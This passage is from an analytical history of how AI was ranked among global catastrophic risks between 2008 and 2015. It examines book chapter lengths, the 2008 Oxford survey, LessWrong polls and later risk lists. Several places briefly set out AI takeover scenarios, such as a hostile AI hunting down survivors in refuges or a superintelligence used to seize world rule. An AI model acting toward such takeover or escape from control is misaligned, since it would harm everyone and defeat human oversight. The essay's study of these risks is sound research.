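| Natural pandemics | 287–307 | 21 |
| Accelerator physics | 346–362 | 17 |
| Supervolcanoes | 205–221 | 17 |
| Comets and asteroids | 222–237 | 16 |
| Totalitarianism | 504–519 | 16 |

Of the twelve hazards, AI has the second-longest chapter, after nuclear terrorism, and it is nearly twice as long as the one on nuclear war. The nuclear terrorism chapter is longer partly because of its long bibliography. Without references, it has about 40 pages and the AI chapter has about 35. Four years earlier, Posner had given superintelligent robots about two pages.

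AI drops to fourth if related chapters count together. The two nuclear chapters have 69 pages, the two on disease have 52 and the two on dangers from space have 41.

The editors warned against reading page counts as a measure of concern. The warning is relevant to the AI chapter because, as they note, Yudkowsky spent a substantial part of it clearing up misconceptions before he made his argument. The chapter on nuclear terrorism could assume that readers already knew what a nuclear weapon was.

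AI also appears in the book's chapter on millennialism, the expectation that the world is about to end or be completely transformed. The chapter, by the bioethicist James Hughes, includes a section on the singularity. In the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Hughes proposed that hopes and fears about technology often follow the same patterns as religious prophecy, including fatalism and excessive pessimism. He thought knowing these patterns would help people assess the real risks.

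### The main challenge, but not yet

In their introduction, Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that AI, unlike pandemics, was not "an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk", and accepted that it was a more controversial cause for concern. Taking a longer view, however, they called machines that surpass the human brain one of the main challenges to humanity's future, and "arguably" the main one.

These judgements are compatible because one is about timing and the other is about importance. The editors put the present risk from both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology at virtually zero, since neither existed, but thought the future risk from nanotechnology could be extremely severe. They reasoned similarly about the climate, writing that greenhouse gases posed no significant risk of global catastrophe for several decades and that the worry was what the gases might do over many decades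 or centuries. So AI, nanotechnology and global warming were all mostly future hazards, but global warming already got more attention, and the editors thought its share was disproportionate.

At the end of the introduction, the editors grouped the hazards by how soon they might become serious. Infectious disease was already a major risk. Nuclear war, the misuse of biotechnology, social or economic collapse and perhaps nuclear terrorism were already substantial risks or would become so within about a decade. Molecular manufacturing, AI and totalitarianism might become more prominent "over a somewhat longer time frame". The editors added that all three were potentially existential, so AI belonged to the group that was least urgent but had the worst possible outcomes.

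Bostrom made much the same division in public. Patterson (2008), in *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, quotes him as ranking nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and economic or social collapse high among near-term to mid-term dangers. He mentioned superintelligent machines and advanced nanotechnology separately, as technologies that "we might develop". Despotism was in the nearer group here but in the later one in the book, so he had probably not worked out the grouping very precisely.

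The editors' advice on priorities leaves AI's position open. They recommended giving most attention to the risks that are "largest and/or most urgent", and observed that a wise person doesn't install a burglar alarm while the house is on fire. Urgency favours nuclear war over AI, but AI has a strong claim on the basis of size. The comparison is also slightly misleading, because a burglar alarm takes only an afternoon to install. A safeguard that took decades to design would be harder to postpone.

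In the meantime, they did call for continuing studies of risks that were potentially large but poorly understood. They named four, which were AI, biotechnology, molecular manufacturing and systemic risks such as totalitarianism. Neither Rees in 2003 nor Posner in 2004 had asked for research on AI.

### Why AI was an unintended consequence

The book sorts hazards into risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts. AI is in the second group, with climate change, pandemics, accelerator accidents and social collapse.

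This follows from how Yudkowsky thought an AI disaster would happen. In the editors' summary, the builders might choose a bad goal for the machine by mistake, or choose a good one and fail to implement it correctly. Neither mistake requires anyone to want a disaster. The same is true of Bostrom's 2002 example of a machine told to solve a mathematical problem, whereas Leslie's main worry about computers in 1996 was that people might replace humanity on purpose.

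Nanotechnology is among the hostile acts because the chapter on it deals mostly with weapons, although it also covers grey goo. Nuclear war is there too, even though it might start by accident. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile, and President Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to launch.

The editors admitted that the sorting was "often fairly arbitrary", pointing out that even earthquakes would do little damage if everyone lived in tents. At the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, two weeks after the book came out, the organisers sorted some subjects differently. They put biotechnology under "Nature" and moved nanotechnology to unintended consequences, alongside AI.

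The label mattered a little more for AI than for the others, because it drew attention away from deliberate misuse. In 2002 Bostrom had considered a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it to rule the world. In the 2008 book, this scenario would have fit naturally in the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism. In their summary of that chapter, the editors mention brain scans, surveillance, drugs and longer lives for dictators as technologies that might keep a regime in power, but not AI.

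### The poll of July 2008

The conference took place in Oxford from 17 to 20 July. According to IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), Bostrom and Cirkovic organised it to bring together some of the book's authors. The lecturers included several astronomers, a particle physicist, an insurance specialist, experts on nuclear weapons and a speaker on the 1918 influenza, but hardly anyone who worked on AI.

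During the conference, the organisers passed round an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, published the results as *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The figures are medians.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
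|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
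| Extinction from any cause | | | 19% |

Nuclear terrorism has the longest chapter in the book but ranks last in the poll for extinction risk. AI's share of the pages happens to match its poll ranking, although the two are barely related for most of the other hazards.

The total of 19% is lower than Leslie's 30%, but it covers a much shorter period. In a database of existential-risk estimates, Aird (2020) converts both to constant yearly rates, 0.23% for the poll and 0.07% for Leslie's estimate, so the participants were about three times as pessimistic as Leslie. A constant rate describes AI risk poorly, though, because the risk from superintelligence in 2008 was practically zero.

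### From seventh place to joint first

AI ranks higher as the outcome becomes more severe. For a million deaths it is seventh of eight, ahead only of nanotechnology accidents. For a billion it ties with natural pandemics for fifth, and for extinction it ties with nanotechnology weapons for first. The estimate for AI only halves between a million deaths and extinction, while most of the others fall much further. Natural pandemics, for example, fall from 60% to 0.05%.

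Any disaster that kills everyone also kills at least a million people, so dividing the figure for extinction by the figure for a million deaths gives a rough chance that a disaster that kills at least a million people will kill everyone. The table below shows the results, then splits the calculation into two steps.

| Hazard | Extinction, given 1 million dead | 1 billion dead, given 1 million | Extinction, given 1 billion dead |
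|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 7% | 33% | 20% |
| All wars | 4% | 31% | 13% |
| Nuclear wars | 3% | 33% | 10% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.2% | 7% | 3% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.1% | 8% | 1% |

On these figures, an AI disaster that killed at least a million people would have an even chance of killing everyone. The chance is about 1 in 30 for nuclear war and about 1 in 1,200 for a natural pandemic. The participants thought an AI disaster would be unusually hard to stop, though not especially likely to happen.

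The last column shows this most clearly. For nuclear war, the estimate falls to a third between a million deaths and a billion, then to a tenth between a billion deaths and extinction, even though the first step multiplies the deaths by a thousand and the second by only about seven, given the world's population in 2008. This makes sense if the last survivors are the hardest to kill. Joseph Cirincione, an expert on nuclear weapons who spoke at the conference, described an all-out war that would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. Reaching a billion deaths would take a nuclear winter and a famine, and even then some people in remote places would probably survive.

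To prepare for such cases, the economist Robin Hanson proposed keeping a small group of people in a well-stocked refuge, perhaps a deep mineshaft, so that they could rebuild society after a disaster. A refuge might make some existential risks survivable, but it would do little against an intelligent enemy that went looking for it. In Reason's *The End of Humanity*, the journalist Ronald Bailey reported Yudkowsky's view that there would be nowhere to hide from a hostile AI. Bailey also wrote that the presenters considered AI and nanotechnology existential risks, but not nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. The poll was less categorical, with nuclear war at 1%.

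The editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, had written that with superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagined it, people might be "either completely safe or altogether doomed", with little chance of anything in between. The participants also gave weight to intermediate outcomes. Half of the poll's 10% estimate for AI is for disasters that kill at least a million people but fewer than a billion. Some respondents may have imagined that people would manage to switch the machine off, or that it would have only limited control over weapons, but the survey had no question about this.

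The threshold effect also explains part of the disagreement between Rees, who was mainly worried about setbacks to civilisation, and Bostrom, who was ranking causes of extinction. The first two columns of the poll better match Rees's concerns, and AI ranks low in both.

### A comparison with Bostrom's list of 2002

AI ranked fourth in Bostrom's 2002 paper and joint first in the poll, but most of that rise comes from changes elsewhere in the list. The poll omitted the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, which Bostrom had put third. The six hazards that appear in both lists are in nearly the same order.

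| Order | Bostrom, 2002 | Poll, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse of nanotechnology | Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI (tied) |
| 2 | Nuclear war | |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Engineered pandemic |
| 4 | Engineered pathogen | Nuclear war |
| 5 | Nanotechnology accident | Nanotechnology accident |
| 6 | Natural disease | Natural pandemic |

The main difference is that nuclear war fell from second to fourth. AI moved up because it was no longer behind nuclear war and was now tied with nanotechnology.

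This resemblance is weaker support for Bostrom's ranking than it looks. He organised the conference, edited the book many speakers had written for, and co-wrote the survey report. Many participants had probably read his paper or heard its argument from someone who had.

AI's rank may also reflect which risks the poll listed. Sandberg and Bostrom said they had not meant to include all of the biggest risks, and invited people to add their own. Several respondents wrote in totalitarian world government, climate disasters, resource shortages and threats that nobody had thought of yet. Others added asteroids, electromagnetic pulses and contamination from returning space probes. Any of these might have ranked above AI if it had been on the form, most plausibly the unknown threats. Sandberg's blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (24 July 2008) lists the conference's main existential worries as bioweapons,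 nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", by which he meant ways of going extinct that people had not yet imagined.

He named bioweapons first, but the poll's estimated chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic was less than half that from AI. He also wrote that nobody took physics disasters seriously, but at least one respondent had written in risks from physics research. Both the post and the poll put superintelligence among the leading concerns.

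### How far to trust the 5%

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. Caution is warranted because their report doesn't give the number of respondents or their specialisms. It does plot the answers as grey dots, which show that participants disagreed.

The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe, which probably raised their estimates for disaster in general. The effect on AI's rank is less clear. Most of the lecturers were experts in other fields and had no professional reason to rank AI highly, but the director of the institute that organised the conference had been writing about superintelligence for years, and Yudkowsky gave a lecture on it.

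The editors describe two surveys that show how much a ranking depends on who answers and what they have in mind. In 2005 the insurer Swiss Re asked executives of multinational companies what most threatened their finances. They ranked computer-related risk first, natural disasters seventh and terrorism tenth, presumably thinking of failed or insecure computer systems rather than superintelligence. In 2007 the World Economic Forum asked business leaders, economists and academics about risks over the next ten years. They ranked pandemics, disease in developing countries and war as the top three by number of deaths.

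Averaging many guesses can improve on a single guess, but only if people's mistakes are independent. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that this is hard to ensure at a conference, where people talk before they fill in the form. They rate opinion surveys as moderately rigorous but poor at handling uncertainty. They prefer structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. They also found that every AI estimate in their review relied on subjective opinion. The poll's reliance on opinion was therefore typical of AI estimates, but its estimates for some other hazards, such as natural pandemics, could have drawn on historical records.

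Sandberg himself warned in his post that asking people for likelihoods invites bias and politics, and that they may confuse probability with concern. Someone who thinks the world neglects AI might write down 10% to make that point.

Missing answers could also have raised the figure for AI. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although they recognised that some people might have meant zero. Suppose seven people are asked about extinction by AI. Five answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and two leave the question blank because they think the idea absurd. The median of the five answers is 5%, but it falls to 2% if the blanks are counted as zeros. Leaving out such blanks would probably affect the figures for superintelligence and nanotechnology more than those for war, since hardly anyone thinks war is impossible.

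Dividing one median by another also needs caution. Beard and colleagues note that medians from the same group don't combine in a straightforward way. The three invented respondents below show how wrong the result can be.

| Respondent | At least 1 million dead | Extinction | Extinction, given 1 million dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 20% |

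The first two medians are the same as the poll's figures for AI, and dividing them gives 50%. But the median respondent thinks that an AI disaster that kills a million people has only a 20% chance of killing everyone. The 50% in the earlier table could be wrong by a similar amount. It would take a much larger error to bring AI down to the level of nuclear war or natural pandemics, so the broad contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages.

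Some of the categories overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, and a war might also involve nanotechnology weapons or an engineered virus. Yet nanotechnology weapons have a higher extinction figure than all wars together. Respondents may have been thinking of attacks by individuals, or the medians may be inconsistent. The choice of categories also affects AI's rank. Nanotechnology has two entries while AI has one, and adding the two nanotechnology figures gives 5.5%, which would put AI second.

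The questions also count deaths differently. Respondents estimated the toll of the single biggest event for pandemics and nanotechnology accidents, but the total toll for wars, nuclear terrorism and AI. Three wars that killed 400,000 people each would therefore pass the threshold of a million, but three such pandemics would not. This may slightly distort the ranking in the first column, but it doesn't affect the extinction column.

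A more serious difficulty is that the 5% combines two questions, whether anyone will build a superintelligence before 2100 and what it will do. Someone who thinks it is certain to arrive by then and has a 5% chance of killing everyone would answer 5%. So would someone who thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The first person should worry mainly about a small danger from a technology that is sure to arrive, and the second about an extreme danger from one that probably won't. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 could regard it as the greatest danger humanity will ever face and still answer close to zero. This problem hardly arises for nuclear weapons, because they already existed.

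Later writers have nevertheless used the figures widely. In Aird's database, a column for the subjective quality of each estimate gives the poll's 19% a weight of 10 and the estimates by Leslie and Rees a weight of 1 each. A group of participants deserves more weight than one author, but ten times as much seems generous for a survey of unknown size whose respondents had just spent several days together. The database also records a disagreement with Beard and colleagues, who had stated that the estimates for individual hazards had no time frame. Aird thought this was a mistake and is almost certainly right, because Sandberg and Bostrom introduce the whole survey as a set of guesses about disasters before 2100.

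### Proposals from the participants

The survey also included a question about what respondents would recommend to policymakers. On nuclear weapons, several wanted disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. They also suggested reducing stocks of highly enriched uranium and making accidental launches harder. There was much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and some discussion of an international body to govern it.

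Respondents disagreed even about the direction AI policy should take. Some proposed that governments avoid funding AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human intelligence. Others wanted crash programmes to develop these technologies, so that they would be in the right hands and could help against other risks. The first view was close to Joy's in 2000, and the second to Bostrom's in 2002. According to Reason magazine, Yudkowsky told the conference that neither money nor regulation offered an easy solution, and recommended mathematical research on how to build a friendly AI.

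Sandberg was more hopeful about the timing, arguing in his post that the risks from AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology were not yet large, so there was still time to devise safeguards before they were needed. The crash programme that some respondents wanted would have left less time to do so, unless safety work moved at least as fast.

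## Publications of 2010 to 2013 that put AI first

In 2008, participants at the Oxford conference rated superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons as equally likely to cause human extinction, and more likely than any other hazard. Over the next few years, surprisingly few publications said that AI alone was the leading concern. Writers who specialised in AI mostly asked readers to take it seriously. The clearest statement that AI outranked every other hazard comes from a reviewer who was describing other people's opinion and had doubts about it.

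People can easily confuse the claims that AI is the largest risk, that it is one of the largest, and that it is the most neglected. Suppose nuclear war has a 3% chance of ending civilisation and 1,000 researchers working to prevent it, while AI has a 2% chance and ten researchers. AI is then the smaller risk but by far the more neglected. A young scientist might sensibly choose to work on AI for that reason, and an onlooker could wrongly conclude that the scientist thought AI more dangerous than nuclear war.

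### The Singularity Institute's papers

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's work. Their stated aim was to "make the case for taking artificial intelligence (AI) risks seriously". They thought many kinds of AI could cause human extinction after an intelligence explosion, but gave no probability and didn't compare AI with any other hazard. They mentioned nuclear risks only as something a well-designed AI might help to avert. For an overview of possible causes of extinction, they referred readers to Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which AI was fourth.

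They were also cautious about dates. Nobody knew how to build a machine with human-level intelligence, so they had little confidence that one would arrive in the next few decades, but they couldn't rule it out. Given the stakes, they thought it best to allow for the possibility. This is a good argument for including AI in a list of hazards, but not for ranking it first.

Their boldest claim was that the first self-improving AI might shape the future, for good or ill, much as the first molecule that could copy itself shaped all later life. They compared human intelligence to that molecule, which was crude but influential because it came first. The institute didn't consider it its job to predict whether AI's effect would be good or bad. Without some such prediction, we can't say whether AI is a greater danger than a pandemic, although one could still think it the more important subject.

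AI's standing had changed much more in the action they proposed. In 2002 Bostrom had suggested no research programme to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and colleagues now proposed four lines of research:

- AI designs that keep the same goals while rewriting their own code
- computer emulations of the brains of people whose motivations are known
- models of how AI and its risks might develop
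- better institutions, including ways to avoid an arms race in AI

The institute said it was too small to do all this itself and invited outsiders to send cost-benefit analyses of ways to reduce the risk. Posner had done such analyses for four hazards but not for AI.

The institute's next major statement went through two versions. In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), an extended abstract, Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom wrote that broadly human-level AI "may be created" this century and that machines far more capable than humanity as a whole might follow fairly soon. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who both worked at the institute, wrote the finished chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). It argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Neither claim ranks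 AI above other hazards, since the same could be true of an engineered pathogen. The chapter was for a book about the singularity, so Muehlhauser and Salamon had no particular reason to discuss pathogens.

In another chapter of that book, Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that a very powerful AI whose goals differed from ours "could be disastrous for humans and what we value". They cited about eight earlier works in support, including Posner's *Catastrophe*. Posner had mentioned the danger from robots but left it out of his analysis. Someone who saw only the citation would probably think he was worried about AI. Citations like these can show that many writers thought a disaster possible, but not how high they ranked it.

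### The launch of the Cambridge centre

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. They named AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as possible dangers. Listing AI first is weak evidence that they ranked it highest. Much of the press coverage was about robots.

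Price traced his interest in the subject to a taxi ride on which Tallinn said he thought he was at least as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. For a healthy middle-aged man, that implies a very high probability of an AI disaster within a few decades. But Tallinn was comparing AI with diseases that kill individuals, so we can't tell from his remark whether he thought an AI disaster was more likely than nuclear war or a pandemic.

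Rees was much less worried. In the University of Cambridge's *Will robots take over the world?* (July 2013), he expected robots with superhuman intellect "within a few centuries". Asked whether advances in AI should scare people, he replied that futurologists who believed in the singularity were the ones who ought to worry. But he also worried that computer networks might come to behave like a single brain with goals contrary to human welfare, which is closer to the danger Bostrom had described than anything Rees had emphasised in 2003. He wanted robots to remain "idiot savants" that could calculate better than people but couldn't outwit them.

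The three founders agreed that existential risks deserved a research centre, but they did not agree on how much of the risk came from AI. The centre was still at an early stage in mid-2013. Its creation shows that AI had become a respectable topic at an old university, but not that it was considered the greatest danger.

### Bostrom's three technologies

The "global priority" in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, is the prevention of existential risks in general, not of any particular one.

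Bostrom began by ruling out nature as a major source of danger over the next century. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which would be very surprising if they had a substantial chance of killing everyone in any given century. At a risk of 1% per century, for example, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about 1 in 500 million. Humanity has no such record of surviving new technologies. He concluded that "most of the biggest existential risks" seemed to be linked to future breakthroughs, and gave advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as examples.

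This makes AI one of the largest risks. It clearly ranks above asteroids and supervolcanoes, and probably above nuclear war, which needs no breakthrough, though the word "most" allows for an exception. Bostrom listed machine intelligence last in the group of three but did not rank the group. The wording is milder than in 2008, when he and Cirkovic called machines that surpass the human brain "arguably" the main challenge to humanity's future. These two publications alone do not show AI rising among the hazards.

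His figures don't separate AI from the other hazards either. He wrote that people who had examined the subject typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%. In a footnote he cited the 2008 poll and the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century. The review used the annual figure to decide how much weight to give future generations, so someone could accept a total of roughly 9.5% without having any view on superintelligence.

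The paper's main argument did not need a ranking either. Bostrom estimated that at least 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. The calculation is the same whether the risk comes from a virus or AI. It gives people a reason to reduce existential risks but does not show which one they can reduce most cheaply.

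### Barrat's book and Baum's review

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, made a much stronger claim in the title of his 2013 book, *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. The title comes from I. J. Good's 1965 remark about the last invention. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the book, Barrat complained that writers nearly always leave out, as Rees had, Good's proviso about keeping the machine under control.

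According to Barrat, writers also tend to omit the first sentence of Good's paper, which states that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat attributes this claim to Good's belief that only better thinking could save people from the many other threats he saw, including pollution and the nuclear arms race. In 1965, Good therefore ranked AI mainly as a remedy. His former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

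Seth Baum, who ran a small think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed the book *Our Final Invention* in Scientific American. After naming climate change, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology, he wrote that some people thought these were "all trumped by one: artificial intelligence (AI)". He added that, outside science fiction, the argument had mainly been confined to "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts".

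Baum did not quite belong to the circle. Barrat was convinced that people were heading for trouble, while Baum was "not so sure" but couldn't rule it out. Baum openly admitted that he had some incentive to agree with the book, since he knew Barrat, the book cited his research, and he was an unpaid adviser to Yudkowsky's institute. His doubts therefore count for more than those of a reviewer with no connection to the subject.

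Baum himself said that AI could matter more than climate change, because the worst effects of warming would take centuries while a transformative AI might arrive within a few decades or even ten years. He also rated a major AI event as much more probable than a major asteroid impact. However, a major impact is so improbable that AI could be a hundred times more likely to cause a disaster and still rank near the bottom of a list of hazards. Baum didn't say how AI compared with nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

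He did argue firmly that people neglected AI. Since NASA and others gave asteroids serious attention, he thought AI should get far more, but it didn't. He wrote that AI risk was "essentially never in the news" and that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover. He compared its position to that of climate change in the 1970s and 1980s, when only a few researchers were concerned. If his account is right, AI can hardly have been the leading concern of society at large.

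### What LessWrong readers feared

The best evidence of opinion just outside the small circle comes from two surveys of readers of LessWrong, the discussion website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many of them knew the argument for AI risk very well. In 2011, about 28% of respondents had been following since the earlier blog where Yudkowsky first published his long series of essays, and 23% said they had read nearly all of the essays.

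Respondents to the 2012 survey chose the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The table gives the number of votes for each answer in 2011 and 2012.

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 272 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 160 |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 155 |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 171 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 137 |
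| Natural pandemic | 89 | 99 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 49 |
| Asteroid | 46 | 43 |
| **Total** | **985** | **1,086** |

An engineered pandemic came first in 2011, 2012 and 2013. AI was only 14 votes behind it in 2011 but 112 behind in 2012, when AI also fell below environmental collapse. AI received 20 fewer votes in 2012 than in 2011, although about 100 more people took part. Counting natural and engineered pandemics as one hazard widens the gap to 283 votes against 180 in 2011 and 371 against 160 in 2012. Working in computing or AI made little difference in 2012, when about 14% of respondents in those fields chose AI and 24% chose an engineered pandemic.

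These results count against the view that AI had become the leading concern, since few groups of that size can have read more about AI. But the question probably lowered AI's rank in several ways.

The deadline is the most obvious reason some respondents may not have voted for AI. The 2011 survey also asked when the singularity would happen. The median answer was 2080, and a quarter of the answers were 2150 or later. In a later discussion of the results, one reader pointed out that people who expected it that late had little reason to vote for AI.

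The ranking also depends on the death toll. Killing 90% of humanity in 2012 would have left some 700 million survivors, more than enough to rebuild. The conference participants polled in 2008 thought engineered pandemics were more likely than AI to kill a billion people, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. The surveys asked about a disaster between these two in severity, so readers could have agreed with the participants and still voted for the pandemic.

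Each respondent also had only one vote. If every respondent gave an engineered pandemic a 6% chance, AI 5% and everything else 1%, the pandemic would get all the votes, even though everyone thought AI was nearly as likely. The votes measure how many people put AI first, which was 18% of those who chose in 2011 and 15% in 2012, but not how probable the others thought it was.

AI and nanotechnology had shared the lead in 2008, but in 2011 only AI was still near the top, while nanotechnology tied for last with asteroids. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the results don't measure a decline in concern about nanotechnology.

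### The lists of 2014 and 2015

Anders Sandberg, who had organised the 2008 poll with Bostrom, published his own ranking in May 2014. Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, listed them in this order:

1. Nuclear war
2. An engineered pandemic
3. Superintelligence
4. Nanotechnology
5. Threats that nobody has thought of yet

Sandberg ended by calling nuclear war "still the biggest threat to our continued existence", which suggests that the numbers are a ranking and not just labels. He assumed one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis every 69 years, with a one in three chance of leading to war, which gives a chance of about 1 in 200 a year. He thought the true figure could hardly be much below 1 in 1,000.

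This ranking is weak because it compares the chance of a war with the chance of extinction. Sandberg wrote that a full-scale nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, but that this wasn't enough to make it an existential risk. The threat to everyone comes from a nuclear winter, and he said there was no good way to estimate how severe it would be. If one nuclear war in 100 killed everybody, his 1 in 200 chance of war each year would become a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction. That is still 50 times the natural extinction rate of about one in a million a year, which was the comparison he was making. But it doesn't show that nuclear war is a greater threat than superintelligence, for which he gave no number.

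He didn't give one because nobody knew whether a fast intelligence explosion was possible, and he thought superintelligence was the risk on his list most likely to be "either massive or just a mirage". Someone unsure which it is could reasonably put it third, as a compromise between ranking it first and leaving it out. He also called superintelligence surprisingly under-researched, a complaint much like Baum's.

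In February 2015, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published a longer list, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. For most hazards, it gives both the probability of a disaster large enough that it could start an irreversible collapse and the probability of the irreversible outcome itself, meaning human extinction or a collapse into lasting misery. The figures cover 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200.

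| Hazard | Disaster that could start an irreversible collapse | Extinction or irreversible collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
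| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |

(The other three hazards, ecological catastrophe, global system collapse and bad global governance, have no figure in the last column.)

AI is the only hazard given a range, from zero to 10%, so its rank depends on which figure is used. At 10%, an irreversible disaster from AI is 2,000 times as likely as one from nuclear war, while at zero AI comes last. Any figure above 0.1% puts AI first in the last column, and that covers 99% of the range. A reader who took the numbers literally would conclude that AI was very probably the greatest existential risk of the twelve.

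Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong did not draw that conclusion. They wrote that less was known about AI than about any of the other risks, and that its only probability estimates came from a small group that included many people "with a passion for AI". They also wrote that many experts considered synthetic biology the most serious future risk, even though its estimated probability was only 0.01%. AI got six pages in the main chapter, as did nine other hazards, while nuclear war and climate change got eight each. Pamlin and Armstrong described all the estimates as placeholders for later work to improve.

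People already in the field helped produce the list, so it is not independent evidence. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, where the foundation held one of its two workshops. Sandberg contributed, and Baum helped with the method for choosing the risks. The same small group had by then produced one ranking with AI third and another with AI either first or last.

### Whose leading concern it was

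Specialists in AI also disagreed about the risk. Between 2012 and 2014, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller approached about 550 people with some claim to AI expertise. In the results given in the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%.

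If the 7% figure is an average, a few high answers could explain why it seems high for a profession that, according to Baum, mostly dismissed the idea. For example, if 90 researchers answer zero and ten answer 70%, the average is 7%, although nine out of ten see no danger. The survey covered only AI, so even respondents who answered 20% may have considered another hazard more dangerous.

AI was therefore the leading concern of fairly few people by the early 2010s. They included the staff of the Singularity Institute, judging more by what they chose to work on than by what they wrote, as well as Barrat and the circle that Baum described. The safest reading of Bostrom's published work is that he considered AI one of the three largest risks. AI was not the leading concern for Rees, Sandberg or most LessWrong readers.

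## Reasons for treating AI as remote or minor

People who ranked AI low, or left it out, usually said that the technology was decades away, that it had no track record from which to estimate a probability, that it belonged to science fiction, or that law and policy could do little about it. The first reason is the best one, and it would justify a low rank on a list of the coming decade's dangers, but most of the catalogues looked ahead a century or more.

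### Decades away

Posner excluded superintelligent machines because he thought they were too far off, and Rees wrote only that they might threaten people "one day". Most forecasters who named a year chose one before or around 2050.

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Stone cited against Posner, worked from hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power in the 2020s. He set out the calculation again ten years later in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, where he expected a freely moving robot with human intellect by 2040:

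- The retina checks about a million small regions for edges or movement, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each check, or a billion a second in all.
- The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits, so matching it would take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second.
- A home computer in 2008 managed about 10 billion, which was 10,000 times too few.

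A 10,000-fold increase is a little over 13 doublings. That takes 20 years if speed doubles every 18 months and 27 years if it doubles every two years, which fits the 20 or 30 years Moravec allowed. But the calculation leaves out software, which Posner thought was the real obstacle. Moravec expected the abilities to follow once computers were powerful enough.

Ray Kurzweil was more precise in his 2005 book. He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, conversing well enough to be taken for a person. He put the singularity at about 2045, when one year's production of computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument and finds no explanation of why a billion should be the threshold. Kurzweil kept both dates in a later interview with Science Friday.

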